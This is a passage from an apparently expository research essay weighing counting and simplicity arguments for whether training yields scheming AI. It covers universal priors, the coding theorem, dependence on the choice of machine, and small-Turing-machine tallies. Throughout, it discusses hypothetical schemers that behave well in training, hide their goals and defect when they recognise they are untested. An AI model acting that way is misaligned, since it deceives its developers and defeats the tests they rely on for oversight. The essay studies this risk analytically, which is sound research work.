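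| One in 2^200 | 1 | 2^(-1200) | About 1,200 bits | Aligned, by 2^100 |

In the fourth row there are about a million billion deceptive objectives and only one aligned objective, but alignment is still far more probable. Scheming is more probable only if there are enough deceptive objectives to make up for the length of each one.

The row of zeros may no longer be a working completion, so the lengths in the fourth column need a different justification. They follow from Epstein and Levin's theorem, unless the set of working objectives contains a lot of information about which programs halt. That seems unlikely here, because the first 1,000 bits already ensure that the goal is long-term, and we can check whether a model scores well by running it on the training data. So if working completions are rarer, the simplest deceptive objective is longer by about one bit for each halving of the class's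 probability, and the two comparisons still agree.

### More than one way not to scheme

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, restated Hubinger's argument in the same thread and questioned its unstated assumption that many objectives would lead a model to scheme but only one would let it score well without scheming. A model's picture of the world might contain many things that correlate extremely closely with reward, and the model could score just as well by pursuing any of them without scheming. Such a model would not be exactly aligned, but it might be safe in practice, for example because it cares only about the near future.

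Hubinger agreed. He said he had chosen the simplest possible formalisation because he mainly wanted to show that a counting argument can be sound and still predict that networks generalise.

Greenblatt's correction can change the result. Suppose that the objectives of non-schemers have 900 bits in common, because they need no instruction to care about the long term, and that another 200 bits specify what they pursue. Fewer of their completions work, say one in 2^120, because non-schemers have to pursue something close to reward. Their total probability is then 2^(-1020). If one in 2^50 completions works for schemers, as in the second row of the table, their total is 2^(-1050). Non-schemers are then 2^30 times as probable, even though there are 2^150 schemers and only 2^80 non-schemers. If only one in 2^190 completions works for non-schemers, their total falls to 2^(-1090), and schemers are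 2^40 times as probable.

The original counting argument is only about how many goals work, and more goals work for schemers. But this advantage has to be worth more bits than it takes to make a goal long-term. That might take very few bits, and a goal without a time limit might even be shorter to write down than one that stops at the end of the episode.

### Is there any counting left?

After reading Greenblatt's restatement, the researcher Alex Turner asked Hubinger whether he had "exclusively made a simplicity argument without any counting involved". Turner read the rest as an empirical claim that gradient descent is more likely to find objectives with short descriptions. When another participant told Belrose that people who make these arguments usually talk about bits and complexity, she also asked whether the arguments were about simplicity and not counting.

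When the things counted are programs for a universal machine, the analysis above supports Turner and Belrose. Whenever the deceptive class outweighs the aligned one by much more than the error terms, its simplest member is also simpler than any member of the aligned class, so the counting argument and the simplicity argument are not independent evidence for scheming.

This does little to weaken Hubinger's case. He told his critics that he had introduced the universal prior only to show that the essay's reasoning was unsound, and that it was not his real reason for expecting deception. He compared the formalism to a proof-checker, which can catch a faulty inference but can't verify whether the premises are true. He also thinks that a is probably greater than l + b. If so, the simplest deceptive objective is shorter than the simplest aligned one, and he doesn't need to count programs.

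One participant replied that Hubinger's symbols merely formalise intuitions, such as the idea that one can divide a network into a world model, a search procedure and a goal, and that this makes the argument harder to criticise. In this case the symbols made it easier to criticise, because the contradiction between b = 200 and free completions is hard to see in a sentence about "many possible goals". But the participant is right that the premises rest on intuition. A proof-checker can't supply the values of a and l for a real model, and Hubinger did not estimate them.

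### Simple, or merely probable?

Carlsmith separates two things that people mean when they call schemers simple. The first, which Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity, is only being more probable to begin with. Suppose a murderer is equally likely to be any of a thousand people in a town, half of whom are men. The hypothesis that the murderer is a man has a probability of 1/2, and one bit of evidence is enough to establish it. The hypothesis that the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog is less probable and takes more bits. The second meaning uses an independent measure of simplicity, such as the length of a program. Occam's razor is a substantive claim because it says that things that are simpler by such a measure are more likely.

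According to Carlsmith, some people who call schemer-like goals simple mean only that training needs less work to reach some goal of that kind. He compares this to a box of gas, where spreading the molecules roughly evenly takes less work than getting them all into one corner, because far more arrangements are evenly spread. The difference in work doesn't depend on how simple any single arrangement is, and he regards the corresponding claim about schemers as the counting argument restated. Belrose and Pope make a similar complaint about simplicity arguments in general. If a language assigns its shortest descriptions to whatever is most likely, then "simple" just means "likely", and we can't use our intuitive sense of simplicity to find out what is likely.

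Hubinger's l and a measure simplicity in the two senses Carlsmith distinguishes, the trivial and the substantive. The length a belongs to one complete objective, so it measures simplicity in the substantive sense. The length l measures how probable the deceptive class is and does not belong to any complete objective. Hubinger is therefore using the trivial sense when he says that the complexity of deception "is just l".

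This does little harm when probabilities come from random programs, because by Epstein and Levin's theorem an ordinary class that is simple in the trivial sense then also has a member that is simple in the substantive sense. Similarly, a typical evenly spread arrangement of the gas has a very long description, but a regular grid is also evenly spread and has a short description.

Carlsmith's warning still matters because it is not obvious that training assigns probabilities as random programs do. If it does not, a class can contain an extremely simple model and still be an unlikely result of training. Carlsmith thinks the counting argument is strongest on its own intuitive terms, without any connection to simplicity. Arguing that way keeps it from reducing to a simplicity argument, but also gives up the measure that made the count precise.

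### How much simpler could a schemer be?

Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have goals that are simpler in the substantive sense, other things equal, because training can select their goals from a wider range. But he suspects the difference is very small.

He starts by estimating how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept such as honesty. He assumes that the model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of them for concepts of this complexity, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average. If a schemer's goal took a single parameter, it would save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model's capacity.

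Even this is too generous, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to imitate an honest model, so its world model already contains the concept. The schemer's program could be shorter only in the pointer, the part that specifies which concept to pursue. Carlsmith illustrates this with pleasure and wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be much harder to represent, but once a model has both concepts, "pursue that" might be equally short for either.

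To get any difference in simplicity, one can imagine that the model keeps its concepts in a numbered database. The number in "pursue concept 15" takes four binary digits, while the number in "pursue concept 125,355" takes seventeen. If some goal that leads to scheming happens to have a lower number than every goal that makes a good non-schemer, scheming is slightly simpler.

Carlsmith then puts a rough limit on this advantage. Suppose the model has 2^50 concepts, or about a million billion. Each can have its own 50-bit number, so an efficient encoding needs at most 50 bits per concept on average. If the simplest suitable goal for a non-schemer takes an average number of bits, and each bit takes one parameter, a schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one in 20 billion for a trillion-parameter model.

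If the probability of a model is proportional to 2^(-K), a difference of 50 parameters matters even though it is a negligible share of the model. The world model may take a trillion bits, but every candidate needs it, so it cancels out of the comparison. The remaining difference of 50 bits makes the simplest schemer 2^50 times as probable as the simplest non-schemer, which gives odds of about a million billion to one.

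Carlsmith notes that Hubinger seems to assume that gradient descent selects models in proportion to their simplicity, but Carlsmith does not take this for granted. He finds the most compelling reason to expect a preference for simplicity to be that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other uses, which should increase the model's reward. If that is the reason, saving 50 parameters out of a trillion would make almost no difference.

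In an intermediate case, halving the probability might take a hundred extra bits instead of one, and a 50-bit advantage would then make the simplest schemer only about 1.4 times as probable. Evidence that networks generally prefer simple functions would fit either rate. So the significance of Carlsmith's 50 bits depends on how steeply the probability falls with length, which he does not estimate.

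We can also repeat the count with his numbers. Suppose half of the 2^50 concepts would make a schemer and only one would make a good non-schemer. If every concept is equally probable, the odds favor schemers by 2^49 to one. The simplicity comparison gives almost the same odds, as we would expect if the two methods measure the same advantage.

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger describes alignment as some number of bits "underwater", meaning that training favours deception by that many bits and developers have to push just as hard in the other direction. He thinks 10 bits would be manageable, perhaps by something as ordinary as combining several models, while 10,000 bits might require a fundamental change in how people train models. He does not know which figure is closer. Carlsmith's limit of 50 bits is much closer to 10, but it depends on the database picture, in which the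 only thing a schemer needs that a non-schemer lacks is a different pointer.

### What could shrink the advantage

A schemer also has to work out why good scores serve its goal and when to stop behaving well. An audience member at Hubinger's talk suggested that this makes schemers more complex. Hubinger answered that it makes them slower but not more complex, because the model does this reasoning while it runs and does not have to store the conclusions in its parameters. Carlsmith thinks the reasoning could still require additional parameters, especially if a real model has no clean division between its goal and the machinery that pursues it. The schemer's advantage is at most 50 bits, so even a very short addition to its program could cancel it.

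The developers' goal may also be simple. The training might reward something like collecting gold coins within the episode, although discussions of scheming often assume that the developers' goal is as complicated as human values. Carlsmith also cites joint work in which Hubinger and others suggest that predicting the next word accurately is about as simple a goal as the simplest long-term goals. This is one reason Hubinger thinks scheming is unlikely in models that have only learned to predict text. In the notation of his formal argument, a is then about as small as l + b, so he cannot assume that schemers have the simpler goal.

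Training may make some goals easier to point to, because a concept that constantly matters during training could get a short number in the database. This would help some schemer-like goals, but it should help non-schemers too, because the goal that the developers specified and the reward are especially prominent in training.

Finally, the usual explanation for why a preference for simplicity works may not extend to goals. If real patterns tend to be simple, a learner that prefers simple theories will make better predictions. But a goal is not a prediction, and unless some form of moral realism is true, there is no correct goal for a simple one to approximate. Carlsmith concludes that training might favour simple goals only as a side effect of a preference for simplicity that is useful elsewhere. Hubinger, by contrast, expects deception mainly because networks rarely overfit, and he sees deception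 as a simple strategy that fits a lot of data. The rarity of overfitting is good evidence that networks learn simple patterns about the world, but much weaker evidence about which of two goals they acquire when both lead to the same behaviour in training.

### Choosing what to count

A puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand shows why a count needs a rule about what to count. A triangle with three equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and we draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? If we choose the two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. If we choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the answer is 1/4. Each method treats a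 different set of possibilities as equally likely, so the question has no single answer until we specify how the chord is chosen.

Hubinger's example behaves in the same way. With a = 1,100, l = 1,000 and b = 200, we get three different results:

| What we treat as equally likely | Odds of deception against alignment |
|---|---|
| Every objective | 2^200 to 1 |
| Every tape | 2^100 to 1 |
| Each of the two classes | 1 to 1 |

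Functions that generalise are extremely rare among the functions that fit the training data, but networks find them anyway. A goal can likewise be rare in every space that seems natural to us and still be a common result of a process that selects for it. Someone who expects AI to be misaligned could reply that good goals are rare however one counts, but this would not show that training is unlikely to produce them. Nor would it show that schemers are common, because non-schemers can have bad goals too.

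Bertrand's puzzle has a correct answer once we know how the chord is chosen. If a machine picks the endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. Similarly, if gradient descent selected programs roughly as coin tosses do, the count of tapes would be the right one, and we could ignore the other two.

### What either side would have to show

In that case, we could compare the classes by adding up bits. For schemers, we would add the bits that make a goal long-term, the bits lost because only some completions work, and any extra bits for the reasoning that scheming requires. For non-schemers, we would add the bits their objectives share and the bits lost because their goals must stay close to reward. The class with the lower total is more probable if the totals differ by more than the error terms and the machine's constant.

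To make a case for scheming, one would have to show that schemers have the lower total length, and that a model's probability falls steeply enough with its length for the difference to matter. The variety of schemers' goals doesn't establish either point.

Opponents of the argument from program length could show either that non-schemers need fewer bits in total, for example because a schemer's additional reasoning takes more bits than its simpler goal saves, or that gradient descent does not weight models by program length, or does so only weakly. Refuting a count of functions would not answer the argument, because it does not depend on such a count.

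## How the result depends on the choice of universal machine

Comparing the lengths of a schemer and a non-schemer in bits requires choosing a universal machine, which sets the language both programs are written in. Counting programs and measuring simplicity agree on every universal machine, up to a constant that depends on the machine. But the choice of machine can change which model is simpler. For any two models, some universal machine makes the first simpler and another makes the second simpler.

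### A language with compulsory comments

The proof of the coding theorem needs a universal machine only in its last step, when the machine reads a fixed prefix and then simulates the decoder.

Suppose we change a universal machine so that, after reading a program of p bits, it reads p more bits and ignores them before printing the output. If an output's shortest program had 1,000 bits, it now has 2,000. The extra 1,000 bits can take any values, so the old program becomes 2^1000 new ones, which together have the same probability as the old one, 2^(-1000). The same is true of every other program, so each output's probability is unchanged. For this output, K(x) now exceeds -log2 of the probability by about 1,000 bits. For an output whose shortest program had a million bits, the gap is about a million bits, so no constant bounds the gap for all outputs.

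We can still write any program in this language. But the new machine is not universal in the sense the theorem requires, because imitating another machine doubles the length of that machine's programs instead of adding a fixed number of bits.

Doubling every length leaves the outputs in the same order of simplicity, but the order can change if the machine requires comments only for outputs that begin with a 1. Suppose that, without comments, the shortest program is 60 bits for an output that begins with a 1 and 100 bits for an output that begins with a 0. With comments, the first output needs 120 bits, so the second is now simpler, but the first is still about 2^40 times as probable.

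A universal machine can have the same defect to a limited extent. Consider a machine that does the following:

- If the first bit is 0, it reads 500 more bits, ignores them, and prints a fixed string z.
- If the first bit is 1 and the next 500 bits are also 1, it runs the rest of the tape on an ordinary universal machine.
- Otherwise it runs forever.

This machine is universal, since a prefix of 501 ones makes it run the ordinary machine. It prints z on half of all tapes, but z has no program shorter than 501 bits, so the constant in the coding theorem must be at least 500 bits for this machine. We could replace 500 with any other number, but each resulting machine would still have a single constant that holds for all outputs.

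### Languages without spare programs

The opposite can also happen, with simple functions not having many programs. Padding rules this out in an ordinary programming language. But in 1958 Richard Friedberg constructed a numbered list of all partial computable functions (those that a program can compute, including programs that run forever on some inputs) in which every function appears exactly once. If we treat the numbers as programs, every function has one program, so the number of programs does not distinguish simple functions from complex ones.

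We could weight each number by its length, but the weight would only measure the length of the function's single program. The weights would also be arbitrary, because we can reorder the list by any computable rule and every function will still appear once.

Friedberg's list is not an ordinary programming language, because no algorithm can translate ordinary programs into it. If one could, we could test whether two programs compute the same function by translating both and comparing their numbers in the list. No algorithm can perform this test for all programs.

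Claus-Peter Schnorr described a class of languages that excludes such cases. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, compare it with a weaker requirement. They call a machine optimal if its shortest programs are as short as those of any other machine, up to a constant. Schnorr's machines, which they call effectively optimal, also need an algorithm that translates every program of any other machine while adding at most a constant number of bits. (These results concern plain programs, which do not mark their own end.)

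Bienvenu and colleagues show that an optimal machine can have at most one program of each length for any output, however simple the output is. We can build such a machine from any optimal machine by running all programs of each length in parallel and keeping only the first that prints a given output. This doesn't change the length of any output's shortest program. So a machine can provide a good measure of simplicity without having many programs of the same length for simple outputs.

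This cannot happen on Schnorr's machines. He proved that an algorithm can match the programs of any two such machines one to one, so that matched programs do the same thing and differ in length by at most a constant c. If one machine has a million programs of up to 1,000 bits for some output, the other has at least a million of up to 1,000 + c bits. The number of programs for an output is therefore similar on both machines, as is the length of the shortest, once we allow for a difference of c bits in program length.

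Even then, an output's share of all programs may not converge as the programs get longer. For example, a language could run programs that begin with 0 normally and make those that begin with 1 print a string that depends only on the program's length, chosen so that every possible string comes up at infinitely many lengths. Each string then accounts for about a quarter or more of all programs up to each of its lengths. By Schnorr's matching, every string also reaches some fixed minimum share infinitely often in every other language of this kind. If we instead count tapes with prefix-free programs, the share converges to m(x).

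### How many programs halt?

The share of programs that halt also varies greatly between languages. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that on an optimal machine, the share of programs up to n bits long that halt does not approach a limit as n grows.

They also use a simple trick to raise or lower the share of programs that halt. They put one extra bit in front of every program and make everything that begins with 1 halt immediately. If a share r of programs halted before, a share (1 + r)/2 halts now. After ten rounds, at most one program in 1,024 runs forever. If everything that begins with 1 runs forever instead, then after ten rounds at most one program in 1,024 halts. Both machines are still optimal, because the original programs become only ten bits longer.

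Small design choices can have a similar effect. *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (2007) considers Turing machines whose tape ends on one side. As the number of states grows, the share of machines that run off the end before they repeat a state approaches 1. A simple algorithm can therefore solve the halting problem for almost all of them. The argument does not work if the tape is infinite in both directions, and the corresponding question for those machines was still open in 2015.

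René David and colleagues found opposite results for two closely related languages. In the lambda calculus, which builds programs by applying functions to one another, almost all long programs finish whatever the order of evaluation. In combinatory logic, which expresses the same computations with a few basic operations, almost all long programs can run forever. The results differ because a long random program in combinatory logic almost always contains any given piece of code, including pieces that loop, while one in the lambda calculus almost never does.

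Whether most programs halt depends on the language. A share of 0.1% and a share of 99.9% differ by a factor of about a thousand, or ten bits, which is much less than the constant the theory allows for a change of language. Whether most models with high scores are schemers also depends on the language, unless schemers outnumber the other models by a factor far larger than that constant allows.

### The invariance theorem

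The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine can matter. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant that bounds the difference between the complexities they assign to any output. The proof only requires one machine to imitate the other. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, writes the result as

K_U(x) ≤ K_U(V) + K_V(x),

where K_U(V) is the length of the shortest prefix that makes U imitate V. Swapping U and V gives the bound in the other direction. The two prefixes can have very different lengths.

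Each extra bit in a prefix can halve an output's probability. When we change machines, the first prefix limits how far one output's probability can fall, and the second limits how far another's can rise. If the two prefixes have c bits in total, the odds between the two outputs can change by a factor of at most 2^c, which is about a thousand for 10 bits and about 10^30 for 100 bits.

### A schemer with a one-bit program

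Müller shows how large the change can be. He takes a string of a million coin tosses, which almost certainly has no short program on an ordinary machine. He defines a new machine that prints this string if the first bit of its program is 0, and runs the rest of the program on the ordinary machine if the first bit is 1. The new machine is universal, and it prints the string with probability more than 1/2.

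We can do the same for a schemer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that on the ordinary machine the simplest non-schemer that fits the training data has a program of 1,000 bits and the schemer has one of 1,100 bits. The new machine runs the schemer when the first bit is 0.

| | Ordinary machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest program for the non-schemer | 1,000 bits | 1,001 bits |
| Shortest program for the schemer | 1,100 bits | 1 bit |
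| More probable model | Non-schemer, by about 2^100 | Schemer, by about 2^1000 |

The new machine needs one bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary machine needs a prefix of about 1,100 bits to imitate the new one, because the prefix has to contain the schemer's program. The theorem therefore allows the odds to change by a factor of up to about 2^1101, and here they change by about 2^1100.

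Half of all tapes on the new machine run the schemer. Counting and simplicity still give the same ranking, but the schemer now ranks above the non-schemer instead of below it. We could just as easily have given the one-bit program to the non-schemer. Shen and colleagues conclude more generally that it makes no sense to call one of two fixed strings simpler without specifying the machine.

### The search for a natural machine

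The new machine looks rigged, because its designer built the schemer into it. We could exclude it by accepting only machines that an ordinary reference machine can imitate after a short prefix, since imitating the new machine takes a prefix of about 1,100 bits. But, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, we then have to choose the reference machine. If we chose the new machine, both machines would pass, because it can imitate itself with no prefix and the ordinary one with a one-bit prefix.

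Müller tried to use this asymmetry to avoid choosing a reference machine. Once a machine has read a bit, it acts on the remaining input like another machine. If we supply random bits and follow only the steps that lead to universal machines, we get a random walk among these machines. The rigged machine turns into the ordinary one as soon as it reads a 1, while the ordinary one turns into the rigged one only after reading a particular string of about 1,100 bits, so the walk should rarely visit rigged machines. If the walk spent a definite share of its time at each machine in the long run, we could average the universal probabilities over all the machines, using these shares as weights.

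Müller proved that no such shares exist. He constructed a series of universal machines in which machine i reads a block of i bits. If every bit is 0, it turns into an ordinary machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the series. The blocks get longer, so leaving the series becomes less likely at each step, and a walk that starts at the first machine has about a 29% chance of never leaving. The walk therefore drifts along the series without settling into fixed proportions. It does settle when restricted to some smaller collections of machines, but then we have to choose the collection.

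A second difficulty is that we can rename the outputs. Suppose each string describes the state of a gas, and one convention lists positions before velocities while another lists velocities first. A program can convert between the two. If the walk settles on one collection of machines, it settles equally well on the collection obtained by changing the convention. If a single collection contained the machines for every such renaming, infinitely many strings would have to be equally probable, which is possible only if each has probability zero.

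Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. His theorems cover only his own method, but the argument about renaming extends to any method that treats all computable names alike. One renaming swaps the schemer with the non-schemer and leaves every other output unchanged, so such a method cannot favour either. Evidence about how real models work might still favour one.

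Some people assume that simplicity is objective and that different measures only approximate it, a view Carlsmith calls "simplicity realism". He does not rely on it. He grants that different measures often give similar results, but notes that this could have many explanations.

### Are the constants small enough to ignore?

Nobody would use the rigged machine in practice. Shen and colleagues expect the constant between two natural programming languages to be several thousand bits, or even several hundred. That hardly matters for a long novel with a complexity of about 100,000 bits. It could matter even less for an advanced model, whose program could be much longer.

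Counting arguments for scheming depend on the difference in length between two programs, and Carlsmith's rough limit on the simplest schemer's advantage was 50 bits. If switching languages can change program lengths by 500 bits, the change is negligible for a trillion-bit model but ten times that limit. The invariance theorem therefore does not guarantee that two practical languages agree about which model is simpler.

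Two languages may still agree on whether the schemer or the non-schemer has the shorter program, even if the constant for translating between them is large. The constant is an upper limit on the added length for every possible output, and translation may lengthen two similar programs by similar amounts. If it adds 300 bits to the schemer's program and 310 to the non-schemer's, the difference between their lengths shifts by only 10 bits. To find out whether the languages agree, we would have to write both programs in both languages, which would require knowing far more about how models represent goals. Carlsmith also says it is unclear to him when such constants matter for this argument.

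### Can more data settle the matter?

The usual defence of universal priors, that enough data outweighs the choice of machine, is largely right for prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, consider a learner that uses a universal prior to predict a computable sequence bit by bit. The total number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine changes this limit only by a constant. Even if a machine initially favours a false theory by 2^1000 to one, the learner can discard the theory once one of its definite predictions fails.

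But data can only favor one hypothesis over another if the two predict the data differently. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to the data. If a schemer and a non-schemer would both give every answer that training rewards, this ratio is 1, so odds of 2^100 to one before training are still 2^100 to one after a trillion examples.

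The limit on the number of errors does not prevent this, because the errors can still occur at any time. A million zeros followed by endless ones is a simple sequence, but a learner that expects zeros makes its first mistake only after a million correct predictions. Similarly, if we expect a schemer to keep behaving well, our first wrong prediction may come when it stops.

Leike and Hutter found a related problem with AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a universal prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions), they construct a universal prior that gives most of its weight to a world that seems normal while the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. Suppose this world has 99% of the weight. AIXI will then follow the policy as long as it expects more than about 1% of the maximum reward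 from doing so. While it follows the policy, its observations are equally likely in this world and in the normal one, so the weight stays at 99%. AIXI could learn which world it is in only by deviating, which seems too dangerous under this prior.

AIXI's own choices keep it from seeing evidence that would distinguish the two worlds. In training, the evidence may be missing because a schemer chooses to behave well. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), exploration can alleviate AIXI's problem, for example by having it sometimes act as if a randomly chosen possible world were real. Similarly, developers could test models during training in situations where a schemer would act differently, but this works only if the schemer does not recognise the test.

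### Predictors that a computer can run

The guarantees about prediction also require an exact universal prior, which no algorithm can compute. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) begins with an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that many people take to rule out a universal prediction method. For any prediction method that a computer can run, an algorithm can generate a sequence by always choosing as the next bit whichever one the method gives the lower probability (or 0 if the probabilities are equal). The method never predicts this sequence better than chance. Solomonoff's prior avoids the problem only because it is not computable.

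Exact universal priors converge to the same predictions with probability 1, so for them the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run. But nobody can use exact universal priors, and the computable approximations that we can use each give probability zero to some computable sequence. These sequences can differ from one approximation to another, so two approximations can disagree forever, even if they see the same data. We could choose only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but we would then be making assumptions about the world that a universal prior was supposed to avoid.

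Sterkenburg distinguishes two senses in which a prediction method could be "universal". A universally reliable method predicts almost as well as we could if we knew what process generates the data. A universally optimal method predicts almost as well as any other method, whatever the data turn out to be. Both standards measure success on the data that actually arrive, so if those data come only from training, a method can meet either standard and still leave us unable to tell whether the model is a schemer.

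### Choosing the machine that fits neural networks

Hubinger proposed looking for a universal machine whose prior generalises about as well as trained networks do. Müller's negative result is no objection to this proposal, because the machine does not have to be natural in itself. But if we choose the machine to fit the networks, it is unclear whether its prior can still tell us anything new about them.

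If we choose the universal machine to fit experimental results, the resulting prior can still predict new results, provided we have enough evidence. Suppose we consider only the machines that some reference machine can imitate after a prefix of at most 1,000 bits. There are fewer than 2^1001 of them, so about 1,000 yes-or-no results could identify one, if each result ruled out half of the remaining machines. Experiments on how networks generalise could easily provide that many results. We could choose the machine using one set of tasks and test its predictions on another. If the predictions succeeded, the prior would have given us information beyond the data we used to choose the machine.

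Choosing a universal machine that matches what we have observed about networks may not help us predict scheming. Suppose a machine matches all of those observations. We can change it to favour programs that behave the same way in every situation we have tested but differently elsewhere. The new machine fits the observations equally well, but it may reverse the ranking of schemers and non-schemers. To choose between the two machines, we would need experiments in which schemers and non-schemers behave differently. Those experiments would themselves be evidence about scheming, and the machine's prior would mainly help us extend their results to new cases.

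Without such experiments, we have to assume that networks prefer short programs for their goals in the same way as for their answers to new questions. Predicting the answers correctly would give this assumption some support but would not test it directly.

Carlsmith often uses another measure, the number of parameters a network needs to encode an algorithm. This avoids having to choose a language and rewrite the algorithm in it, and it counts a resource that is limited during training. The network's architecture then takes the place of the universal machine, but it is not guaranteed to be able to imitate other machines with only a fixed increase in program length, as the coding theorem requires.

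## Program counts measured on small machines

We can measure program counts for very small machines by running the programs and tallying what they print. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2014) did this for Turing machines with five states and two symbols in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*. They then used the coding theorem to estimate K(x) for an output x as -log2 of its frequency.

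### Every machine with five states

A five-state machine has ten instructions, one for each combination of a state and a symbol on the tape. Each instruction either writes a 0 or a 1 and halts, or writes a 0 or a 1, moves left or right, and switches to one of the five states. That gives 2 + 20 = 22 options per instruction, so there are 22^10 (about 26.6 trillion) machines. Each machine starts on a blank tape, and its output is the contents of the cells it has visited when it halts.

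Symmetries reduced the number of machines that had to run. A machine's mirror image prints the same string backwards, for instance, so only one of the two has to run. This and similar shortcuts left 4/11 of the machines, and 42% of those could not halt because they had no halting instruction. The simulator also stopped machines that were certain to move in one direction forever or to repeat a two-step cycle, and it stopped any others still running after 500 steps. The whole run took 18 days on 25 processors.

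Few machines halt after a cutoff of 500 steps, though some run far longer. In a test sample of 12.3 billion machines, only 50 halted between steps 500 and 5,000. In 2014 the longest known run of a five-state machine that halts was 47,176,870 steps, and *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) later proved that this is the maximum.

Soler-Toscano and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the running times and estimated that the cutoff misses about 6 × 10^(-173) of halting machines. That can't be right, because the sample contained machines that halted after the cutoff, and with a share that small it almost certainly would have contained none. The sample suggests that the cutoff misses about 2 in 100 million halting machines, plus any that run beyond 5,000 steps. This makes no difference to the estimates for common strings, but the estimates are much less reliable for the rarest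 strings in the tables, some of which have frequencies of about 5 in a trillion.

The table shows the 20 most frequent strings.

| Strings | Share of all outputs, for each string | Estimate of K in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 17.5% | 2.5 |
| 00, 01, 10, 11 | 10.0% | 3.3 |
| 000, 111 | 2.37% | 5.40 |
| 001, 011, 100, 110 | 2.29% | 5.45 |
| 010, 101 | 2.20% | 5.51 |
| 0000, 1111 | 0.41% | 7.9 |
| 0001, 0111, 1000, 1110 | 0.34% | 8.2 |

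The machines printed 99,608 different strings, including every string of up to 11 bits, but the 14 strings of up to three bits made up 93% of the outputs. Among seven-bit strings, 0000000 and 1111111 were the most common. Strings such as 0000001, with one different bit at the end, came next, followed by 0101010 and 1010101. The rarest were 0001011, its reverse, and those two strings with 0 and 1 swapped.

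Short strings are so common because of padding, the instructions that a machine never uses and that can therefore be anything. A machine prints a single bit only if it halts at its first step, which leaves its other nine instructions free. There are 22^9 such machines for each of the two halting instructions. Each further instruction a machine uses leaves one fewer free and so divides the number of copies by 22, equivalent to about 4.5 bits.

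A full tally for six states would need about 3,600 times as many machines as one for five. According to *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (2026), researchers can only list part of that space or sample from it. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) instead uses the minimal language Brainfuck, and runs about 2.3 billion programs for up to 100,000 steps each.

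### Do other machines give the same ranking?

The rankings from four-state and five-state machines have a rank correlation of 0.93 over the 1,832 strings that both produce. (A rank correlation of 1 means two lists have the same order, and 0 means they have no overall tendency to agree.) This shows that the ranking is fairly stable as the machines grow, but both lists come from the same kind of machine.

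*On the Algorithmic Nature of the World* (Zenil and Delahaye, 2009) had already found correlations between tallies from Turing machines and tallies from quite different systems, such as cellular automata, which update a row of cells by a fixed local rule. *Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution* (Zenil, Badillo and colleagues, 2017) extended the comparison to machines too weak to be universal. The rankings were again correlated, and the paper concluded that algorithmic probability accounts for up to 60% of the preference for simple strings even in the weakest machines.

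Leyva-Acosta, Acuña Yeomans and Hernandez-Quiroz (2024) ran a more demanding test in *An additively optimal interpreter for approximating Kolmogorov prefix complexity*. They designed a small programming language, IMP2, with prefix-free programs, and proved that it can imitate any other prefix-free machine using a fixed number of extra bits. They then ran all 2.2 trillion programs of up to 40 bits, which printed only 145 different strings. Over all strings of up to six bits, the ranking by frequency has a correlation of 0.85 with the one from Turing machines. But among strings of the same length, the correlation is 0.0 for every length from three to six. The overall correlation therefore comes mostly from longer strings being rarer on both kinds of machine.

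The zeros mostly reflect how IMP2 prints its output. IMP2 stores numbers and converts them into strings at the end, and smaller numbers tend to have shorter programs, so its ranking within each length roughly follows numerical order, from 000 to 111. In the Turing machine tally, swapping 0s and 1s doesn't change a string's frequency, so 000 and 111 are equally frequent. Any ranking with this symmetry has a correlation of exactly zero with numerical order, because each string's contribution cancels that of its opposite. The zeros still show that an innocuous design choice can determine which of two short strings is simpler.

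Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, found a similar bias in a language related to Brainfuck. Its tape starts out full of zeros, so outputs with many zeros take fewer instructions to produce. They ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions and removed the bias by treating 0 and 1 symmetrically. The resulting description lengths correlate at 0.91 to 0.92 with the estimates from Turing machines. Part of this correlation may again arise because both methods favor short strings.

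### Vitányi's objection

These tallies count programs, but Vitányi (2020) argues in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* that they don't also estimate K. He puts the coding theorem's constant at "much larger than, say, 100 bits" because of the decoder used in the theorem's proof. The estimates he discusses are below about 20 bits, and even the rarer strings in the five-state tally have estimates of only about 37 bits, so an error of 100 bits would be larger than any of these estimates.

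He adds that the experimenters have not shown that their machine is universal in the strong sense the theorem requires. He also finds that the probabilities given by a formula in a related paper add up to infinity. The five-state tally avoids this problem because it divides each count by the number of machines that halted.

Zenil (2020), in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity*, replies that the method is not meant to prove that the constant is under control or that the machine is suitable. He considers these empirical questions and points out that different machines agree on the most frequent strings, which the theory did not predict. He quotes Chaitin, who took this agreement as a sign that the choice of machine matters less in practice than people had assumed. Zenil also objects that Vitányi himself estimates K with ordinary compression programs, which have unknown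 constants of their own and are nearly useless on short strings.

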